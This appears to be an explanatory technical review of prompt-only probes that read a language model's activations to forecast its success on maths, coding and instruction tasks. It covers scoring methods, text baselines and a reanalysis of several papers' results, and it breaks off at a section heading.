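# Predicting a language model's reasoning and instruction-following success from its prompt activations

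## How a probe reads a prompt and how its forecasts are scored

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, a maths problem or a list of instructions, it generates a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. By the time the first token of the response appears, the network has already processed the whole prompt, producing a vector of numbers at each layer for each token position. These vectors are called the model's activations, and anyone with access to the model's internals can save them.

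A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a language model's activations to predict some property, while the model stays frozen. Early probes mostly predicted facts about the text, such as whether a word was a noun. A prompt-only probe makes forecasts from the activations available after the model has processed the prompt and before it has written anything. Researchers have used such probes to predict whether a model will solve a maths or coding problem, how hard the problem is, how long the model will reason before answering, and whether its response will follow an instruction.

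Probes are appealing partly because they take little compute. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reliable estimate of a model's chance of success normally takes several full attempts at the problem, and long reasoning makes every attempt use a lot of compute. A probe needs only one pass over the prompt and the multiplication of two vectors. Probes are also of scientific interest, because a probe that works is evidence that the outcome was partly predictable from the model's state before it wrote anything.

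### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and collects a weighted mixture of information from them. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the existing vector.

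Since every step is an addition, the activation at one position after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{FFN}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $\text{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added and $\text{FFN}_k$ is what the feed-forward network added. The formula leaves out some rescaling that real models do between steps. This running total is the residual stream, a view Ferrando and colleagues take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Most probes read the residual stream rather than somewhere inside a layer because it is the only channel by which the parts of a transformer pass information across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

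After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which gives a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The token position at which a probe reads matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the prompt "What is 17 times 23?", the activation over "What" would be the same if the rest of the question were about the weather. Only the residual stream at the end of the prompt has had access to all of it, and the model computes the first token of its response from the vector there. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses activations from the final token of the question.

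In chat models, a few more tokens usually follow the question because the software wraps the user's text in a chat template, a set of fixed markers: one closes the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and in some reasoning models a further marker opens the reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues treat each of these closing tokens as a candidate place to read the activations. Because the tokens are identical for every prompt, any difference between two prompts' activations at the same marker must come through attention from the earlier text or from the marker's position in the sequence. The activation at a question's own last token also partly reflects which token that is, such as a question mark or a bracket.

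A probe at the end of the prompt reads only one position. The model may store information at an earlier token and retrieve it later, while writing the response. Poor predictions from this probe are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### Making a probe

The researcher starts with a set of prompts whose responses can be graded and splits it into training, validation and test sets. They run the frozen model over each prompt and store the residual-stream vector at every layer and position that might be useful. The model then answers the prompt. For maths, a program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the correct one, and that grade becomes the label for the stored activations. A stronger model, or the same model allowed to reason for longer, would get different grades on the same prompts, so its probe would have to be trained separately.

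The last step is to fit a rule that turns an activation $h$ into a score. Most papers on this topic use one of three simple rules, each defined by a list of weights $w$, one for each number in the activation.

For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is logistic regression, which outputs a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

The constant $b$ shifts all forecasts up or down, and some researchers leave it out. With $y_i = 1$ for a success and $y_i = 0$ for a failure, fitting means finding the weights that minimise

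$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\right] + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The bracketed part punishes confident mistakes heavily. The last term punishes large weights, with $\alpha$ setting how severely.

Where the label is a number, such as the share of attempts that succeeded, ridge regression predicts $\hat s = w^\top h$ and minimises the squared error plus the same penalty:

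$$\sum_i \left(s_i - w^\top h_i\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2$$

This has an exact solution, $w = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1}H^\top s$, where the rows of $H$ are the stored activations, $s$ is the list of labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is important because there can be more weights than training examples. An activation often has several thousand entries, while one of the datasets used by Lugoloobi and colleagues has only 640 training problems. In that case, a fit without a penalty can generally reproduce any labels, even random ones.

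The difference-of-means direction involves no fitting in this sense. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the activations of all the questions that the model answered correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Suppose activations had only two entries, with the successes averaging $(4, 3)$ and the failures $(1, -1)$. Then $w = (3, 4)$, its length is 5 and the midpoint is $(2.5, 1)$. A new prompt with activation $(4.5, 1)$ scores $(2 \times 3 + 0 \times 4)/5 = 1.2$, which puts it on the success side. The score is a distance along a line and has no upper limit, so nobody should read it as a probability.

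Researchers use the validation data to choose a probe's layer, position and penalty. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a separate probe for each combination, with eight values of the penalty $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 10,000. For a model with 28 layers and four closing positions, that would come to $28 \times 4 \times 8 = 896$ probes. The best validation score among so many probes is partly due to luck, so they score only the chosen probe on the test set, and only once. For the same reason, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions that they use only to choose the layer.

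A researcher could also replace the linear rule with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that no single weighted sum expresses. But a more flexible probe can also learn more of the task itself, instead of relying on information already present in the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe scores well on those, it is good at memorising, and its score on the real labels is weaker evidence of what the activations contain. Their method suits labels attached to single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. Forecasts about whole prompts differ even more from single-word labels.

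### Scoring a ranking

Accuracy is a poor measure for these forecasts. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate, but it can't distinguish the problems the model solves from the ones it fails.

The standard alternative for yes-or-no labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. For example, a model might solve three problems that the probe scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and fail two that it scored 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes.

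The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off above which a forecast counts as "success", and it can be computed from the raw difference-of-means score as well as from a probability. However, the number of pairs can make a small test look more reliable than it is. If a model solves 28 of 30 competition problems, there are 56 pairs, but they involve only two failures, and a change in the score of one failed problem can move the AUROC by as much as 0.5.

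For labels that are numbers, the usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Suppose a model's true success rates on five problems put them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the probe ranks the same problems 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. With no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of problem $i$ and $n$ is the number of problems. Four gaps of one place give $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Unrelated rankings give about 0 and exactly reversed ones give -1. A Spearman correlation of 0.5 is thus a real if moderate signal, while an AUROC of 0.5 is no signal at all, and it's easy to slip when the two stand side by side in a table of results.

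The four forecasts differ in which kind of label they have:

| Forecast | What the label records | Type of label | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a maths or coding problem | Whether the answer is correct under a stated decoding rule, such as one greedy response or a majority vote | Yes or no | AUROC |
| Difficulty of the problem | For people, a rating that item response theory derives from test-takers' results; for a model, its success rate over repeated samples | Number | Spearman correlation |
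| Reasoning length | How many tokens the model writes before its final answer | Count | Spearman or another correlation |
| Compliance | Whether the response satisfies the instruction | Yes or no | AUROC |

Each row is defined independently of the others. For example, a model may immediately solve a problem that most students miss, or reason for thousands of tokens and still answer incorrectly. A response of three false sentences still follows an instruction to answer in three sentences.

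A probe can rank problems well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Dividing every score in the five-problem example by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the average forecast to 0.056, even though the model solved 60% of the problems. Forecasts are calibrated when, for example, the model solves about 80% of the problems that get a forecast of 0.8. Forecasts can also be calibrated without ranking the problems at all. A forecast of 0.6 for all five problems would be perfectly calibrated on that set but have an AUROC of 0.5.

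The common repair is Platt scaling, which passes the probe's score $s$ through one more logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+c)}}$$

Lugoloobi and colleagues fit this curve on the validation data. As long as $a$ is positive, the problems stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. This step is therefore unnecessary for finding the hardest tenth of a set of problems, but it is needed for weighing a model's chance of success against the price of running it, because that comparison uses the predicted probability itself.

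### Comparing with the text alone

A probe may get a high AUROC only because it has recovered the length or topic of the prompt from the activations. Long problems tend to be harder than short ones, and a question about an obscure person is harder than one about a famous person, so a predictor that used only length or topic would score above chance without any access to the model. Evaluating a probe therefore requires text baselines, which are predictors that get the wording of the prompt and the same labels but no activations.

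The crudest baseline counts words. TF-IDF, a more refined baseline, represents a prompt by the words it contains and multiplies each word's count by the logarithm of $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of prompts in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a set of maths problems, this gives "find" almost no weight and "icosahedron" a lot. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit ridge or logistic regression to both kinds of feature and tune the penalty as they do for their probes.

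A stronger baseline uses an external embedding, a vector from a separate model that represents the meaning of the whole question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use OpenAI embeddings with 3,072 entries, and train both logistic regression and a more flexible method based on decision trees to predict each model's grades from them. These predictors use a good summary of the question but no information from inside the model that will answer it. The researchers also compare their probe with the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model states when asked. This tests whether the probe improves on asking the model, though it isn't strictly a text baseline because the model has to generate a response.

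The model computes its activations from the prompt with fixed weights, so in one sense they can't contain anything that the text lacks. A powerful enough predictor with enough graded examples could match any probe from the text alone. But a probe that beats the text baselines can show that the model's own processing has put the relevant information in a form that a simple rule can pick up from limited data. This evidence is weak if the baselines only count words. A probe that beats TF-IDF but hasn't been compared with a good embedding might be detecting only the kind of problem, which any decent text encoder could also detect.

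### Readable information and used information

Even if a probe beats all of these baselines, it cannot show that the model consults its own estimate of success and acts on it, for example by reasoning longer when the estimate is low. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe's score does not show whether the model's predictions depend on the information the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The direction the probe finds may also represent something other than expected success. If a model is bad at geometry, for example, a direction that separates geometry from algebra will forecast its failures fairly well.

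None of this need matter if the goal is only to forecast. Barez and colleagues accept probes as detectors even where they support no causal claim, and a geometry detector can still predict failures. It may stop working on a new set of problems, which is one reason to care what a probe detects. Claims about how the model works require an experiment that changes the activations.

Steering is such an experiment. The researcher picks a direction $v$, which can be the weight vector of a probe or a difference of means, and adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

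$$\tilde h = h + \beta v$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. If $v$ came from a probe for reasoning length, we check whether the model now reasons for longer. If it came from a probe for compliance, we count how many more responses satisfy their instructions. This test suits success at maths less well, because $v$ may track an ability the model lacks, and adding a vector does not supply that ability.

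Removal is the opposite test, under the name of amnesic probing. It subtracts from the activation whatever lies along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

Both tests can give ambiguous results. Pushing activations along one direction can disturb several features at once, and Barez and colleagues warn that it may produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. They count a consistent change as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation. Repeating the experiment with a random vector of the same length is a useful control, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. If behaviour stays the same after removal, the model may never have used the information, or it may hold a second copy that the experiment did not remove.

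## Whether the model will solve a maths or coding problem

If a language model attempts the same maths problem five times, it may get it right twice. Whether it "can solve" the problem depends on how a researcher scores the five attempts, so probes trained on different scoring rules predict different things.

### Success rates and decoding rules

The attempts differ because the software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model has computed. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The success rate on a question $q$ is the chance that a response sampled in this way ends in the correct answer $y^*$:

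$$s(\pi, q) = \Pr_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\text{answer}(a) = y^*\right]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model together with its sampling settings, and $\text{answer}(a)$ is the final answer that a program extracts from the response $a$. Nobody can observe this chance directly, so researchers sample $K$ responses and take the share that are correct:

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer}(a_k) = y^*\right]$$

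A decoding rule instead produces a yes or a no. Lugoloobi and colleagues use three. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so there is only one response to grade. Maj@K samples $K$ responses and grades only the most common final answer. Pass@K counts a success if at least one of the $K$ responses is correct.

Take an invented problem whose answer is 42. The model's greedy response ends in 42, and five sampled responses end in 42, 36, 36, 42 and 36. The labels are then:

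| Measure | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.4 | Two of five samples are correct |
| Greedy | Success | The single greedy response is correct |
| Maj@5 | Failure | The commonest answer is 36 |
| Pass@5 | Success | At least one sample is correct |

The success of a majority vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. With a true success rate of 0.4, if every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the correct answer wins a vote of five only 32% of the time, and a larger vote lowers that rate. If every wrong attempt gives a different answer, two correct attempts are enough to win, and Maj@5 succeeds 66% of the time. Pass@5 succeeds with probability $1 - 0.6^5 = 0.92$ in both cases. Pass@5 makes most sense for code, where a user can run tests on five programs and keep one that works, but someone with five candidate answers to a maths problem usually has no such test.

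Sampling also limits how well any prompt-only probe can predict a single attempt. All attempts at the same problem start from the same activations, so the probe has to give them the same probability of success. If the model solves a problem half the time, the best possible prediction for each attempt is 0.5.

### Sampling error in the labels

An estimated success rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{K}}$$

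If the model's true success rate on a problem is 0.5, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with fifty. Five samples can give only six different estimates, and a model with a true success rate of 0.9 on a problem will solve it in all five samples 59% of the time.

Sampling error in the estimated success rates lowers a probe's score even when the probe is right. If the true rates in a test set were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that predicted every one exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with rates estimated from five samples, compared with 0.98 for fifty. Lugoloobi and colleagues use fifty samples for the small Qwen models but five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because sampling from it takes a lot of compute. Noisier labels would therefore explain part of any lower correlation for GPT-OSS-20B.

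Majority votes also have some of this noise, since a second batch of five samples can produce a different majority answer. Greedy labels have none of it, but a problem that the model solves in 55% of samples can get the same greedy label as one it always solves.

### The main experiments

Lugoloobi and colleagues, at Oxford and University College London, ran the broadest of these tests. Their models include a general Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5-Math models (1.5 and 7 billion) and two Qwen2.5-Coder models (3 and 7 billion). They also tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The other is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

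They divide the problems as follows:

| Dataset | Contents | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition-style maths | 6,000 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 4,784 | 1,195 | 1,319 |
| E2H-AMC | American Mathematics Competitions | 640 | 160 | 2,975 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | A harder invitational contest | 598 | 149 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | The same contest, a later year | – | – | 30 |
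| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 458 | 114 | 341 |

The main probe is linear and reads one of the closing tokens of the chat template. For comparison, they train a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units on the same activations, along with the TF-IDF and word-count baselines. Their main results for maths are AUROCs averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025:

| Model | Label | Accuracy on MATH | Linear probe | Neural network | TF-IDF | Length |
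|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Greedy | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Maj@5 | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Greedy | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maj@5 | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Greedy | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maj@5 | 58.3% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
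| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Maj@5 | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | Maj@5 | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | Maj@5 | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe beats both text baselines in every row of the table except Qwen2.5-1.5B under greedy decoding, where word count predicts better. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy success is generally easier to predict than majority success, perhaps because greedy labels are less noisy, but that majority success is easier to predict for weaker models.

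Neither pattern holds up well when the average is split by benchmark. The average gives the 30 problems of AIME 2025 the same weight as the 5,000 problems of MATH. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC on MATH is 0.837 with greedy decoding and 0.838 with Maj@5. Most of the apparent advantage of greedy decoding for this model comes from AIME 2025, where the AUROC is 0.911 with greedy decoding and 0.712 with Maj@5. The model solved two of the AIME problems with greedy decoding and five by majority vote. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC is slightly higher with Maj@5.

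Qwen2.5-1.5B is a more extreme case. It solved one AIME 2025 problem by majority vote, so an AUROC of 0.931 on that dataset means that this problem scored above 27 of the 29 others. With greedy decoding it solved none, so AUROC is undefined. The model's two averages, 0.85 and 0.68, therefore can't be measuring the same thing.

The results on MATH alone are much more trustworthy. The linear probe scores about 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 0.77 for TF-IDF and 0.70 for length, and a lead of 0.07 on 5,000 problems is far too large to be chance. Success is therefore easier to predict from the activations than from the problem's word frequencies. But Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train a predictor on a good text embedding, so we can't tell how much of that gap a better text-based predictor would close.

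### Does longer reasoning make success harder to forecast?

In the table, the probe's average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's reasoning effort rises from low to high, while the model's accuracy on MATH rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. If this is a real loss of signal, probes will fail on the models that use the most computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues think it is real, and suggest that extended reasoning changes the representations so that a linear rule separates successes from failures less well. They cite as evidence the neural network, which still has an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort.

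The paper's appendix gives the results for each dataset. The failure counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies and the number of test problems. The average excludes AMC.

| Dataset | Failures, low effort | Failures, high effort | Probe, low | Probe, medium | Probe, high | TF-IDF, low | TF-IDF, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 670 | 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
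| GSM8K | 132 | 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 18 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.602 | 0.339 |
| AMC | 1,181 | 485 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.692 | 0.625 |

MATH shows no decline. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, and without that dataset the average would drop from 0.81 to 0.77.

At high effort, the model solves 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (93.3%), which leaves 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The probe's AUROC of 0.375 means it ranked 21 of those pairs correctly. The standard error is around 0.2, and even that is optimistic with only two failures. Another table in the same paper gives 0.286, or 16 pairs, for what should be the same probe. A probe trained on MATH problems and tested on the same 30 gets 0.679. These high-effort results are compatible with almost any view of what the activations contain, so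 they shouldn't be in the average.

The neural network's recovery disappears for the same reason. At high effort it does worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). Its higher average comes entirely from AIME 2025, where it scores 0.858, or about 48 of the 56 pairs. The 485 failures on AMC could have settled the matter, but the paper lists identical figures for both kinds of probe, to three decimal places at every effort level, which looks like a copying error. On AMC success rates, the network does far worse than the linear probe at high effort.

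The declines on AMC and GSM8K still need explaining. The fall of 0.10 on AMC is about seven times its standard error, so noise in the test set can't explain it. The fall of 0.087 on GSM8K is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Scarce failures can also hurt the probe's training. If GPT-OSS-20B fails the training problems about as often as the others, then at high effort the probe has roughly 480 failures to learn from on MATH, 270 on GSM8K, 105 on AMC and 22 on AIME. MATH shows no decline, while AIME shows the biggest. This pattern suggests that the shortage of failures may contribute to the decline, since a probe trained on only 105 failures may easily overfit. The AMC probe's results are consistent with overfitting, as its validation and test scores differ by 0.02 at low effort and by 0.07 at high effort.

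Lugoloobi and colleagues tested each probe trained on MATH, where failures are plentiful, on GSM8K. The scores barely changed with effort, at 0.710 for low, 0.725 for medium and 0.692 for high. At medium effort, the MATH probe even beat the probe trained on GSM8K itself, which scored 0.629 in that comparison. Most of the GSM8K decline therefore seems to come from how the GSM8K probe was trained, since the activations still contain information that a MATH probe can use.

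TF-IDF's score falls too, by 0.067 on AMC and 0.043 on GSM8K. TF-IDF doesn't use activations, so a change in the model's representations can't explain its decline. Either the scarcity of failures hurts both predictors, or the failures that remain at high effort are less regular than those at low effort. Human difficulty can be predicted from the prompt activations almost as well at high effort as at low effort. It would be odd if longer reasoning made the model's own difficulty harder to predict from those activations but left human difficulty almost unaffected.

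However, the AMC decline is larger for the probe than for TF-IDF, and some of the extra decline may be a real loss. Longer reasoning has more places to go wrong or recover, and the prompt doesn't determine which tokens the software will sample. A direct test would be to remove low-effort failures from the training set until only as many remained as at high effort, then retrain the probe. If its AUROC fell to the high-effort level, the scarcity of failures would be enough to explain the decline. The paper doesn't include this experiment.

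The best evidence for a real loss of predictability comes from comparing four models in the Qwen2.5-7B family. On MATH, the probe's AUROC is 0.769 for the base model, 0.838 for the chat version, 0.846 for the maths version and 0.739 for the DeepSeek distillation, which reasons at length. The distilled model fails about 430 test problems, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B does at high effort, so neither noise nor a shortage of failures explains the low AUROC. But the probe reaches 0.855 for GPT-OSS-20B, which has similar accuracy on the same problems. Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't make success unpredictable, and the cause may be something particular to how DeepSeek trained this model.

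Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, provide some independent evidence on whether reasoning training makes a problem's difficulty harder to detect from prompt activations. They paired six reasoning models with matched ordinary models and trained ridge probes on the activation at the last prompt token. On competitive programming problems, the two groups' activations moved in clearly different ways during generation, but the prompt probes showed no matching difference. However, the probes were trained to predict a difficulty score fitted to the results of 32 models, so a probe could predict that score well and still miss failures specific to the model whose activations it uses.

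Most of the fall from 0.78 to 0.64 is noise from two AIME problems. The per-dataset results also show a real decline on AMC and probably on GSM8K, and at least part of that decline comes from having too few failures to train on.

### Coding problems

For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues forecast Pass@5 on LiveCodeBench. They split the problems by date, based on each model's release, so that the model is less likely to have seen the test problems during its own training.

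| Model | Solved (Pass@5) | Linear probe | Neural network | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.91 for a small coding model is the highest among the paper's main results. TF-IDF, which uses only the words of the problem, reaches 0.86 for the same model and slightly outperforms the probe for the DeepSeek model. The probe's high score is therefore not enough to show that small coding models represent their own limits well.

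With 341 test problems, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.03. The 0.05 lead for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is therefore only suggestive, although the similar lead for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B supports it. The 0.02 deficit for the DeepSeek model could easily be due to chance. The probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B also has only around 64 successes to learn from, because the model solves about one problem in seven. A more flexible predictor can do badly with so few, as the neural network's 0.56 shows.

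A predictor based on the wording of the problems probably does well because LiveCodeBench takes them from several contest websites, each with its own stock phrases and range of difficulty. The wording can therefore identify the site, which is a good indicator of how likely the model is to succeed. The probe could also be detecting the site from the activations.

GPT-OSS-20B solves 77 to 79% of the coding problems, and its probes score 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. TF-IDF scores in the mid-0.60s. The differences between effort levels are small and go in both directions, so the coding results give no further support to the idea that more effort makes success harder to predict. Across the models, activations add perhaps 0.05 to the score from the words alone, and sometimes nothing measurable.

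### Other forecasts made before the first token

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had already tested the same kind of forecast on older models in *Knowing Before Saying*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to reason step by step through three sets of maths problems: Olympiad problems, Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA). They used greedy decoding and limited each response to 512 tokens. For each model and dataset, they collected 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems, half of which the model had solved, so plain accuracy is a fair measure of the forecasts and guessing gets 50%.

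The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes the last prompt token's activation as input. The baseline is the same kind of classifier using embeddings from BERT, a 2018 text encoder that has no information about the model being tested. BERT is a stronger baseline than TF-IDF but much weaker than current embeddings.

| Model | Dataset | Probe | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
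| Llama-3.1-8B | Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% |

Accuracy and AUROC are different scales, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the AUROCs from Oxford. If the scores of successes and failures form bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 76.4% on balanced data corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.85, and 60% to about 0.64. The two papers' results therefore roughly agree on how well a probe can predict success at maths.

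The probe is more accurate than BERT in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads are weak evidence on their own. Afzal and colleagues also report the probe's accuracy at whichever of 33 layers did best on the test set, which favours the probe somewhat because they made no comparable selection for BERT. Still, the probe's lead in all six comparisons makes it likely that the activations add some predictive information to the text.

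What the activations add is less clear. Llama-3.1-8B's Olympiad responses average 402 tokens, close to the limit of 512, and a response cut off at the limit usually won't contain an answer. Some of the 76.4% may therefore come from predicting which problems need long solutions. Grading errors also matter, because GPT-4o mini labelled the training data, and human annotators who graded the Llama test sets agreed with it on 91 to 95% of responses.

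Afzal and colleagues then repeated the prediction after each tenth of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B on Olympiad problems, accuracy with the complete response was 75.9%, no better than with the prompt alone. On AQuA, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 69.4% for Llama and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral-7B. BERT's accuracy on the Mistral responses also rose, from 60.1% to 71.8%, apparently because Mistral often writes that the options must be wrong when its result matches none of them. So most of what a probe can detect is available before the first token in some datasets, but in others much of it appears only as the model works through the problem.

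Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report much higher figures in *Stop Before You Fail*. They trained linear classifiers on activations at the last prompt token of four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and two distillations of DeepSeek-R1, the larger with 32 billion parameters. The classifiers' accuracy at predicting whether the model would solve a problem was 96.7 to 98.9%, again on balanced data.

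The 98.9% accuracy more likely reflects the choice of problems than the model's knowledge of its own abilities, since the results from Oxford would otherwise look very weak by comparison. Zhang and colleagues pooled several benchmarks and split the pool at random. The four contests in their evaluation supply only 120 questions, and a fifth of those would make a test set of 24, too small to produce an accuracy of 98.9% in one run. The pool very likely also includes their two larger datasets, with about 1,500 questions each: GSM8K, which consists of grade-school problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions designed to defeat current models.

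A classifier can do well on such a mixture with almost no information about the model. Suppose the model solves 95% of GSM8K and 10% of Humanity's Last Exam. On equal numbers of questions from each, always predicting success on GSM8K and failure on Humanity's Last Exam would be right 92.5% of the time. The two benchmarks are also easy to tell apart from their text. GSM8K questions average 47 words and contain few mathematical symbols, while Humanity's Last Exam questions average 111 words and contain many. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may partly reflect question difficulty. They ran checks within and across benchmarks, but still describe the signal's generality as an open question.

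In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) fine-tuned copies of reasoning models to read a finished chain of thought and forecast how likely the original model was to repeat its answer on another run. These forecasts measure consistency rather than correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Removing the reasoning from the input made the forecasts worse, which suggests that, for this target at least, a prompt-only probe misses useful information that even adding the final answer would not fully supply.

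*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) deals more directly with correctness. It studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and reads those activations early in the reasoning, before the answer is fixed. The activations add little to forecasts across different questions once the baseline includes question difficulty, but they can still help distinguish a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. A probe at the end of the prompt can only make forecasts across questions, so if the result also holds for ordinary models, much of the probe's success at predicting maths performance may come from detecting hard problems.

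## Forecasts of reasoning compared with forecasts of factual recall

A probe trained on trivia can forecast which other factual questions a language model will answer correctly, but it does little better than guessing on maths word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found this in six models and suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may rely on different internal mechanisms. Results in the same paper's appendix are evidence that success at reasoning can be forecast from the prompt, even though a probe trained on trivia does it poorly.

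### Early results on transfer from trivia

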